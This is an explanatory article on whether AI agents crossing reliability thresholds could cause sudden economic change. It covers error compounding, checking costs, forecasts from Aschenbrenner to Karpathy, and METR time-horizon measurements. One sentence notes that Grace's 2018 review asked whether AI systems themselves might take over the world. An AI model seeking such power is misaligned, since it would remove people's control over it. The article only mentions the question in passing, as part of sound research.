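# Agent Reliability Thresholds and Sudden Economic Change from AI

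## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, with little or no human direction. Economists and forecasters disagree about how agents will affect work and output, and much of the disagreement is about timing. Some expect a slow rise over decades, while others expect little change at first and then a jump. One argument for the jump concerns reliability. It holds that an agent saves little labour while it makes mistakes so often that somebody must check its work, but saves nearly all of the labour once mistakes are so rare that checking is no longer worth the trouble.

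The argument tries to explain why AI seems to have had little economic effect so far, even though it can now do some work that hardly any person can. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four economists at the US Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), mention the apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet they judge AI's effects on the labour market so far to be "small and somewhat mixed", and its effects on productivity to be small as well. US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, but Syverson (2026) points out that the acceleration began when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy, which is evidence against AI being the sole initial cause. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine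 in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity at their own firms over three years.

In *New Paper*, a summary of their measurements of agents at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that unreliability is one possible reason, among others, why rapid labour-market effects have not appeared. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a sceptical essay covering events up to June 2026, gives the same explanation and expects the unreliability to last. Forecasters who expect a sudden economic change can also accept this explanation, but they conclude that if unreliability is holding the effects back, the effects should arrive once agents become reliable.

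### Terms, and a refund desk

An airline that receives a thousand refund requests a day could use an agent to handle them. For each request, the agent would have to read the customer's message, find the booking, apply the fare rules, calculate the refund and pay it. The agent's accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed, so at 90% it gets a hundred refunds wrong every day. Engineers count high success rates in nines, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Two nines is 99%, or ten wrong refunds a day, and three nines is 99.9%, or one wrong refund a day.

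Reliability is the broader idea of how far a system can be counted on. It covers how rarely the system fails and how consistent, predictable and harmless its failures are. If an agent always fails on group bookings and nothing else, the airline can send those bookings to a clerk. It can't do this with an agent that has the same accuracy but fails at random, because it doesn't know in advance which bookings will go wrong.

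In assisted work, a person checks or corrects what the machine produces, while in unattended work, someone uses the output without a person having checked each piece. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say that AI coding assistants have been widely adopted despite their errors because people review their work. They add that people may put up with unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from an agent that works unattended.

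The choice between these ways of working depends on two costs. The checking cost is the cost of having a person review the output, whether or not it contains an error. The other is the cost of an escaped error, which is one that nobody catches before the output is used. In an example with invented figures for the refund desk, a clerk costs 40 cents a minute and needs eight minutes to handle a request by hand ($3.20). Checking the agent's work on a request takes five minutes ($2.00), since the clerk has to open the booking and reread the fare rules. An escaped error costs the airline $200. The example assumes that the clerk catches every error and redoes those requests by hand, and it leaves out the agent's running cost.

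| Agent's accuracy | Cost per request, checked | Cost per request, unattended | Clerk's minutes under the cheaper way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.32 | $20.00 | 5.8 |
| 98% | $2.06 | $4.00 | 5.2 |
| 99% | $2.03 | $2.00 | 0 |
| 99.9% | $2.00 | $0.20 | 0 |

Raising the agent's reliability from 90% to 98% cuts its errors by four fifths and saves the airline 26 cents a request, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves $1.80. The reliability threshold, the level at which the cheapest way to do the task changes, lies just under 99%. These results depend on how long checking takes. If a clerk could check a refund in thirty seconds, assisted work would already have saved most of the labour, and crossing the threshold would save little more.

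### The five premises

To get from a refund desk to an economy the argument needs five premises.

1. Long tasks need very low error rates, because errors accumulate from step to step.
2. For each task there is a level of reliability at which checking stops paying and the firm removes the person.
3. Jobs and firms change only when their weakest step has passed that level.
4. Many tasks pass at about the same time.
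5. Firms adopt unattended agents soon afterwards.

Premise 1 follows from multiplying the success rates of individual steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that mistakes are never corrected, so an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better. Progress is commonly measured by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI system succeeds at it at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Neither rate is high enough for the airline to replace its clerks. Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), and they expect each nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last. They don't trust a linear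 extrapolation of their own data, which reaches perfect reliability in three years.

The refund table shows premise 2 in its simplest form. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets two conditions for automation. The agent must produce the output cheaply, and a person must be able to verify it affordably. The paper counts verification as lasting for as long as someone is liable for an undetected error, so an investor who approves an agent's choice of start-up bears a verification cost for years, even if he read the file quickly. When verification and undetected errors are both that expensive, a human may still be the cheapest worker.

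Automation may also replace the person gradually rather than all at once. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats automation as a spectrum on which a firm picks a point. If the refund agent's confidence distinguished its good answers from its bad ones, the airline could let it settle the half of cases it was most confident about and send the rest to clerks. Rabanser and colleagues describe this arrangement for automated code review. The time clerks spend on refunds would then fall in stages as the agent improved.

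Premise 3 concerns the weak link, the step in a job or firm whose poor performance limits the value of all the others. An agent may pay refunds flawlessly, but if it can't spot a forged medical certificate, the airline keeps people at the desk. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), an AI Impacts review begun by the researcher Katja Grace, contains an early version of this idea. It reviews reasons to expect a jump in progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every kind of ability. The argument is that a system needs a minimum level of every ability to replace a person, and by the time it reaches that level in all of them, it will be far better than people in some. A driverless car that is safe enough in all circumstances might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles. On this view, gains in other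 abilities have limited effect until the weakest one is good enough, and then they take effect together.

The review answers that computers can usually help people without replacing them entirely. For example, computers already navigate for human drivers, so that benefit came before full automation. The review concedes that some of a computer's strengths can't be used this way, such as its speed, which doesn't help a car while a person is steering.

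The main support for premise 4 is that a handful of companies train most of the models on which agents run, so one new release can improve agents in many trades at once. The main difficulty is that the thresholds are far apart. If an escaped error on the refund desk cost $20,000 instead of $200, as it might in medicine or construction, the threshold would move from two nines to four. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general training methods will make agents better across the board or whether each weakness will take its own painstaking work. Agents would be more likely to cross the thresholds in many trades at around the same time if general methods work than if each weakness has to be fixed separately.

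Premise 5 is about diffusion, the spread of a technology among those who could use it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) uses a cost comparison much like the one in the table to predict near-zero adoption followed by rapid diffusion, rather than the smooth S-shaped curve usual in such studies. It predicts that waves of restructuring will follow big gains in capability, falls in running cost, or events that make the machine less risky to use, such as a regulator's certification. The derivation assumes that firms switch as soon as the comparison favours the machine. Firms that have to redesign their work first will be slower. *AI's Reliability Gap* accepts that this explains some of the delay, though it is sceptical of the optimistic version of this explanation.

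### What "sudden" can mean

People who argue about sudden change often have different quantities in mind. The narrowest is the labour that goes into one task. On the refund desk, this labour falls from five minutes to none on the day the airline stops checking. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to imply that drop.

A firm's costs change gradually at the threshold, because the two ways of working cost the same there. An airline that barely crossed it would dismiss its checkers and save almost nothing. Its costs would then fall steeply with each further nine of reliability, but they would drop suddenly only if reliability itself jumped, as when a new model takes the agent from 98% to 99.9% and the cost of a request from $2.06 to 20 cents. Even then, refunds are only one of an airline's expenses. For its total costs to fall much, the steps that the rest of the business depends on must cross their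 thresholds too, which is premise 3.

A sudden fall in an occupation's employment also depends on premise 5, because one airline's decision hardly changes the number of refund clerks in a country. Most employers must switch within a few years of each other. Demand for the service must also not grow enough to offset the saving, a condition the five premises don't include. When a service becomes cheaper, people may buy much more of it, and the occupation may shrink slowly or not at all.

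A jump in national output requires all five premises to hold. If machines took over the work of an occupation that earns 1% of national income, and did it at no cost, the direct gain would be a one-time increase of about 1% of output. The national accounts would show a break only if this happened to many occupations together, as in premise 4.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress, a step in the level or the rate, from progress that is merely very fast. Sudden changes in economic data will nearly always be the fast kind, so the definition of "sudden" needs a time limit, and a sensible limit depends on how long people have to adjust. A year is reasonable for one task or one firm's costs, since that is a budget cycle. Five years suits an occupation. If careers last forty years, retirement alone would remove about an eighth of its workers in five years,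 so an occupation that halved in that time would have to push people out. Five years also suits national output, provided that growth rises well above its earlier range. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues do not expect such a sudden change. On average, they expect their firms' productivity to rise by 1.4% over three years.

### Two threshold arguments from 2018

The reasoning predates today's agents. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which introduced the AI Impacts review, Grace (2018) asked whether advanced AI would let a small group of people, or the AI systems themselves, take over the world. But two of the arguments she collected are about economic value, and together they contain much of the later case for a jump.

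The "payoff thresholds" argument holds that smooth technical progress can produce a jump in what the technology is worth. For example, boats improve gradually until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts gives an economic reply. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if it fired at just over 500 metres a second than at just under. Makers whose guns fire at 100 metres a second would work to develop the faster gun, even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The speed of guns would then jump, but value for money would not jump much, because buyers would pay far more for the faster gun. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

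The reply fits agents less well than guns in one respect, because the effort of adding another nine of reliability goes largely into development, and the developer can then copy the result cheaply. The review answers that software is always easy to copy, and that a new program usually displaces one that was only slightly worse and just as widespread. This seems right for the airline's costs, because an agent that is 98.9% reliable is worth almost as much to it as one that is 99.1% reliable. But it is wrong for the clerks, because that small difference determines whether anyone checks the agent's work at all. The objection is therefore much stronger against a jump in value than against a jump in the labour used on a task.

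The second argument, the "human-competition threshold", is a reason to expect a jump from AI in particular. People do most of the world's work, so a machine's value could change enormously when it goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, and that even compared with one particular person, the machine will be better at some tasks and worse at others. A sharp threshold would need something like a rule that an employer must hire one or the other. Premise 3 is in effect an attempt to supply that rule. If a job's value depends on its weakest step, the employer can't simply use the machine for the tasks it does better.

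The review judged both arguments weak. It measured a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that arrive at once, and found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, with around five verified cases. At the recent growth rate of 2.2% a year, a ten-year jump in US productivity would raise output per hour by almost a quarter in a single advance. Someone can expect an occupation to be lost in five years without expecting a jump that large. Grace found none of the arguments very compelling yet, but wrote that many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability, "so I am probably missing things".

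## What forecasters have predicted

Grace collected her arguments before language models could do office work. Since 2024, forecasters have written about agents that already exist or seem close, and some have given dates for their predictions. Few mention a reliability threshold by name, so readers have to partly infer which of the five premises they accept.

### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a jump in the economic value of AI in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expected chatbots to develop into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company much like a new employee. It would message colleagues, use ordinary software and work independently for weeks to finish a project.

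Aschenbrenner expected a jump because weaker models are slow to integrate. A firm can profit from one only after changing its procedures and building software around it, while a drop-in worker needs far less preparation. He thought it plausible that drop-in workers would arrive before firms had finished integrating the weaker models, so that the rise in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

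Suppose the airline with the refund desk needs two years to connect a weak agent to its booking system and reorganise its clerks. If a drop-in worker arrives after eighteen months and can start a month later, the airline gets no benefit from AI for 19 months and then almost all of it at once, even though the models improved smoothly. Slow adoption makes the jump bigger in this case, although it is usually a reason to expect gradual change, provided that only the weaker agents are slow to adopt.

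The argument also depends on reliability, though the passage gives no failure rate. An agent that a manager has to check every hour can't work alone for weeks. Under premise 1, the agent would also need a very low error rate at each step, unless it corrected its own mistakes, as Aschenbrenner expects. But if the firm has to build a system of checks around the agent, much of the integration work is still necessary.

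Aschenbrenner wrote that the world was on course for AGI by 2027. By AGI he meant systems that could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. He said the forecast had large error bars. Developers might run out of training data or end up with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers, and regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. He thought AGI was more likely to arrive this decade than later because spending on training can't keep growing so fast after that. He conceded that AGI might be a long way off if the scale-up didn't produce it within five to ten years.

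### Driverless cars as a warning

In the LessWrong post *Why I take short timelines seriously*, NicholasKees (2024) was baffled by anyone very confident that AI would not take off this decade. A commenter replied that AGI might fail to arrive within ten years because of regulation, or because language models, like driverless cars, might prove very hard to improve from 99% reliability to the 99.9999% that productive work requires.

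Someone asked why this would prevent AGI, since a system could be highly skilled but unreliable. One participant replied that in driving, reliability is part of the skill. The same participant would hesitate to employ an AI software engineer that was excellent 99% of the time but otherwise failed in weird ways that no human would, because supervising it would be stressful. On this argument, which is premise 2 from the employer's side, firms would not hand over control until AI passed a reliability threshold, and AI would not transform the economy until then.

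Another participant in the thread proposed using robots wherever the damage from a 1% failure rate is tolerable. They could clean a shop after closing time or work in a mine with no people in it. They would sometimes break a toilet or push over a shelf, but the owner would still save money as long as repairs cost less than wages. The commenter guessed that this could automate 25% to 50% of the world economy, and expected firms to add more uses as the error rate fell.

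The commenter didn't derive the percentages, but the reasoning is the same as for the refund desk. Because the harm from an uncaught error varies enormously between tasks, the proposal implies that adoption would spread gradually. Driverless cars are unusual because nearly all their value depends on meeting one very strict reliability threshold.

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance suggests why other kinds of AI had seemed to advance so much faster than driverless cars. Researchers usually score a model by its average performance, but a driverless car has to match people in the worst case. If office work also depends on worst-case performance, good benchmark scores will overstate how close agents are to replacing office workers.

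In *Self driving car bets*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) wrote that driverless cars had tempered his forecasts, but he still gave at least a 30% chance to "truly crazy stuff" within ten years. He noticed that people working on driverless cars had tended to think a 30% chance of success by July 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% by July 2033 was too low. This is a difference between the two cases, though it depends on which researchers he respects.

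### An imagined crisis in 2028

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, drew attention far beyond the forums. Citrini published it on 22 February as a memo dated June 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

In the memo's scenario, the trouble starts with coding agents that are only fairly good. After their abilities jump in late 2025, a competent developer can use them to copy the core of a commercial software product in weeks, "not perfectly or with every edge case handled", but well enough that a customer facing a $500,000 renewal might consider building its own version. In one example, the customer stays with its supplier but gets a 30% discount. The supplier loses revenue without any agent working unattended,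 because the customer only needed a credible alternative.

The suppliers then cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI. The memo describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen by a seventh even though its AI budget has quadrupled. The workers it dismissed buy less, so other firms lose sales and cut their own staff. Citrini sees "no natural brake" on the process.

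Richard Johnson (2026), in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?*, disputes that a crash could happen within two years and that nothing would slow it. He argues that firms have to redesign their work, settle who is liable and satisfy regulators before they can replace staff, and that no economy could do this for millions of jobs in that time. He adds that consumer spending makes up 68% to 70% of US output, and that if it collapsed, firms would expect lower returns and stop investing in AI.

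Citrini anticipated the second objection. In its scenario, firms buy AI to cut costs, so falling sales give them more reason to buy it. That reply seems fair for firms choosing between an employee and an AI subscription. It is weaker for companies that build data centres, because they need customers who will still have money several years later. Johnson's first objection is more serious, because the scenario depends on premise 5 holding in nearly every white-collar industry at once.

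Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay was partly responsible for that week's dip in share prices. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities wrote a rebuttal, which Fortune (2026) described as a systematic debunking.

### Laboratory heads and junior staff

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes this and summarises his reasons. Amodei argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people with clear roles, whereas AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once and is rapidly losing its weaknesses. These reasons support premise 4, but they don't address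 how rarely an agent must fail, and the word "could" doesn't specify how likely the displacement is.

AI agents could eliminate many entry-level jobs well before anyone trusts them to work alone. Tawil writes that even people who expect large job losses think employers will at first keep teams to direct the agents and verify their output, especially in law, medicine and finance. On the refund desk, the clerk who used to do the work now checks the agent, which uses up most of the saving. In a law firm, however, a partner already reads what junior lawyers draft. If an agent's drafts are no worse than theirs, the partner does about the same amount of checking and the firm needs fewer juniors.

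### Decades rather than years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who worked on the reliability measurements, make the best-known case that AI's economic effects will rise slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but to take decades. Tawil groups them with others who see three obstacles: agents can't yet do many complex tasks, they aren't reliable at the tasks they can do, and firms take years to reorganise around a new technology.

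These forecasters agree with much of the threshold argument on reliability. Tawil, for example, notes that a firm may have to check everything even when a model is right 99% of the time. But they expect firms to need these checks for a long time. In high-stakes fields, developers must find and fix unusual cases through repeated testing, which took more than two decades for driverless cars. If each field needs its own version of that work, premise 4 is in doubt.

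Optimists and sceptics can each cite a benchmark result from March 2026. GDPval, an OpenAI test, uses professional tasks that take a person seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's newest model, as good as or better than a human professional's in 83% of cases. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take a person several days, and the best agent completed 4.17% of them to a human standard.

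The longer projects may explain much of the difference, as we would expect from premise 1, but the two tests also differ in the kind of work they use and how it is judged. Most firms would still have to check the work even with the better result, since about one piece in six was worse than the human version. Newer models have since come out, so these scores are better evidence of why people disagreed in the spring than of what agents can do now.

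Nathan Witkin is more pessimistic in *AI's Reliability Gap*, where he doubts that AI will displace most white-collar labour in the foreseeable future. He thinks the evidence may not support such a forecast even in five or ten years. His main argument is that benchmark scores rise roughly in a straight line only when computing power grows exponentially. He estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2022. Yet in June 2026 no model succeeded on 90% of the tasks in any of the realistic benchmarks he reviewed.

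He adds that recent gains have come disproportionately from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Much office work has no such answer, and people disagree about what a good result looks like. Developers are building practice environments for tasks such as financial modelling, but businesses change, so an expensive training run may be out of date before it recovers its cost. This is also a reason to doubt premise 4.

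Witkin admits that nobody can predict reliability with much confidence, because researchers have only just begun to measure it. He also accepts that benchmark scores mostly follow an S-shaped curve as computing power grows. Scores on such a curve rise fastest in the middle, so an agent that succeeds on 40% of realistic tasks could soon reach 80%. The curve flattens near the top, where agents would still need several more nines of reliability to reach the threshold. Witkin's evidence is therefore stronger against agents doing demanding jobs unattended than against rapid improvement in assisted work.

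Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on driverless cars from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expected agents to take about a decade, rather than a year, to work like an employee or intern (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said that firms don't hire agents as interns because the agents "just don't work". For example, they couldn't remember what they were told and were poor at using a computer. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult, and said that his ten-year estimate came from intuition after about fifteen years in the field.

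Later in the interview, Karpathy described progress on driverless cars as a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of effort. Rabanser and colleagues expect the same of agents. On the refund desk, such steady progress would still end in a sudden drop in labour. Karpathy nevertheless expected AGI to blend into the 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries.

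It is hard to see how growth could stay so steady if agents took over a large part of the economy within a decade. If, over ten years, machines took over work that earns 10% of national income and did it at no cost, annual growth would be about one percentage point higher during that period. Growth would stay at 2% only if other sources of growth weakened or AI merely replaced them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's position is indefensible, partly because it amounts to denying that AGI would be AGI.

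The economist Robin Hanson also expects steady change, because of the past record of automation. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, he and Keller Scholl studied 832 US occupations from 1999 to 2019 and found that the job features that best predicted automation had not changed. Their data end before ChatGPT, so they can show only that no automation revolution had begun by 2019.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the whole economy rather than from research alone. They expected people to notice this broad change as it happened. Even a continuous change could be severe, and Tawil quotes Barnett's guess of a roughly one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years.

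### If machines could do everything

In his unfinished 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham argues that slow adoption would not limit AGI's economic effects. He defines AGI as a machine that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. In his example, there are initially 100 million such machines, each equal to one worker, and their number doubles every year. Once capital catches up, the economy's potential output also roughly doubles every year.

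He then assumes that adoption is very slow, so actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level. Because the gap is so large, actual output still almost triples, growing 3.5% in the first year and 56% in the fifth. In this scenario, national output rises suddenly by the five-year standard even if premise 5 fails badly.

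The draft mistakenly gives one third as the immediate rise in output from doubling labour. In the standard model it uses, where labour earns two thirds of income, output would rise by 59% if capital stayed fixed. If potential output grew by only 59% a year, actual output would still be about two thirds higher after five years.

The larger difficulty is the definition of AGI. A machine that can do everything leaves no task to act as a bottleneck, so Cunningham says that an economy with bottlenecks, by definition, does not yet have AGI. In his terms, economists who expect bottlenecks to keep growth modest are predicting that AGI is decades away. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "AGI" means, though he doubts that this explains all of it.

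A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected annual growth up to 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than if AI progressed slowly. That would make the economy about 45% larger after 25 years, which is a large gain but far less than if the economy doubled every year.

The table sorts the main forecasts by the premises they use, and adds an observation that would count against each of them.

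| Forecaster | Accepts or relies on | Rejects, doubts or can do without | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Unattended work (2), many remote jobs at once (4), quick adoption of strong agents (5) | Quick adoption of weaker agents | Firms get most of the value from weaker agents first |
| Citrini Research | Many jobs at once (4), quick adoption (5) | Very low error rates (1), an end to checking (2) | US job openings stay above 5.5 million in late 2026 |
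| Amodei | Many fields at once (4), quick adoption (5) | An end to checking (2) | Entry-level white-collar employment in 2031 is near today's level |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Very low error rates (1), checking until errors are rare (2) | Many tasks at once (4), quick adoption (5) | Many industries use unattended agents for high-stakes work within ten years |
| Witkin | Very low error rates (1), checking until errors are rare (2) | Many tasks at once (4) | Agents soon pass 90% on realistic office work, run after run |
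| Karpathy | Agents must work dependably before firms employ them (2) | A jump in national output | Growth rises far above 2% as agents spread |
| Cunningham | No weak link remains (3), all tasks at once (4) | Quick adoption (5) | Machines can do every human task and growth barely changes |

### Agreement on reliability, disagreement on jobs

Tawil sorts the debate about work into three camps. The alarmed, such as Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. The patient, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect several decades of gradual change. The excited expect AI to create more work for people than it destroys. The camps disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs.

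The excited camp includes people with opposite views about reliability. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan can agree with Amodei that machines will soon be very capable and still predict more employment, because cheaper services leave customers with money to spend elsewhere and make new businesses possible. The economist David Autor is closer to the patient camp. Many who share his outlook think people will stay employed doing the parts of most jobs that agents keep failing at. Autor calls this a possibility that depends on how society uses AI, and says it isn't a forecast.

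The number of jobs left after automation depends heavily on demand. In Tawil's self-checkout example, four kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers. The shop would have to sell four times as much, with the same ratio of kiosks to supervisors, before it employed four people again. Shoppers won't buy four times as many groceries, but customers might buy four times as much software if its price fell far enough. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless.

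The excited camp's historical evidence includes a study Tawil cites, which found that Finnish firms that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, as they used the new machines to make new products. Growth at these firms doesn't establish that total employment rose, because they may have taken customers from competitors that then dismissed staff.

The camps may also be right at different times. Tawil suggests that adoption problems could hold AI back for years, until a research breakthrough removes the main bottlenecks and the predictions of the alarmed or excited camps suddenly come true. This would match the threshold argument if the breakthrough were in reliability. However, a preliminary MIT study that Tawil cites found fast but gradual improvement on many kinds of work, and projected that near-perfect performance would come considerably later than 2029,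 which could give workers time to adjust.

### Changes of mind

Since 2025, some forecasters have moved their predictions earlier and others have moved them later. Karpathy has since said that coding agents went from hardly working to working in December 2025, two months after his interview. That brings the expected date forward for programming, but it doesn't show that agents can yet do the varied work of the intern he imagined.

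According to Tawil, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever used to expect fast progress. He now says that models generalise dramatically worse than people do and calls the problem "very fundamental". Poor generalisation matters to a firm deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work, because the agent may do well on familiar cases and fail on the first unfamiliar one.

Cunningham revised his view in the opposite direction without citing any new measurement. After two years of work on the economics of AI, he felt that he had never seriously asked what would happen if computers could do everything people do. He says he usually answers alarm with historical parallels, and would be glad if somebody talked him out of his new opinion. Witkin expects the next revisions to favour the sceptics. In June 2026 he predicted that, within three months to a year, some forecasters of rapid automation would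 admit they had confused capability with reliability.

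## How reliability is measured and how it falls as tasks get longer

Witkin claims that forecasters have confused capability with reliability. Whether that is true depends on how often agents fail and on how long the task is. The best-known measure of progress is the length of task at which an agent fails half the time. A firm that wants to stop checking an agent's work cares about failures that happen once in a hundred or a thousand attempts, which are much harder to observe. Researchers mostly infer how often these rare failures happen from the common ones, using some version of premise 1.

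### How errors add up over many steps

Under premise 1, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ, provided that steps fail independently and the agent never repairs a mistake. At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent needs 99.99% reliability per step, two more nines than the firm wants for the whole task.

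In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to argue that progress that seems to be slowing on short tests can still be fast on long tasks. If an agent completes each step with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 34 steps at 98%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task the agent can manage, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

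They also tested whether p stays the same throughout a task. They gave models a simple artificial task along with the plan and facts it required, so the models could fail only in carrying out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more errors when the record of their work already contained some. Larger models had the same weakness, although models that reason at length before answering were less affected. Where accuracy falls like this, a calculation based on first-step accuracy is too optimistic.

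Error recovery has the opposite effect. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes the hundred-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs and saw that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. An agent that misreads a fare rule, for example, gets no error message, whereas a programming agent often learns of a mistake from a failed test.

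### Measuring length in human time

Real work seldom divides into equal steps. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR's current suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR timed paid professionals on most of the tasks and averaged their successful times. A researcher estimated the time for each of the rest.

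An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project beforehand. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do the work an experienced employee does in a day.

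Estimates for the best models are very uncertain. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, which is too few to narrow that range. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

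The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizon estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

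### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in human time. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

success rate = 2^(−t/H)

H is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. The formula is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps. The horizon at any other success rate p is H times log₂(1/p), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of H and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of H. An agent that completes twelve-hour tasks half the time should complete ten-minute tasks 99% of the time.

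The available measurements don't fit a constant failure rate, which predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustments in METR's March note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours, but warns that its suite can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

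| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent with a constant failure rate | H | 0.32 H | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 3 h | at least 5 |

Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts. An agent with a given 50% horizon succeeds more often than the model predicts on very long tasks, but fails more often on short ones.

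### Why the curve is flatter

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. He concluded that they become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which could happen if the riskiest part is understanding the problem at the start. Other researchers had reached a similar view by fitting a curve whose shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and lower when it declines. One such fit gave 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, so on this measure human success falls even more slowly as tasks get longer.

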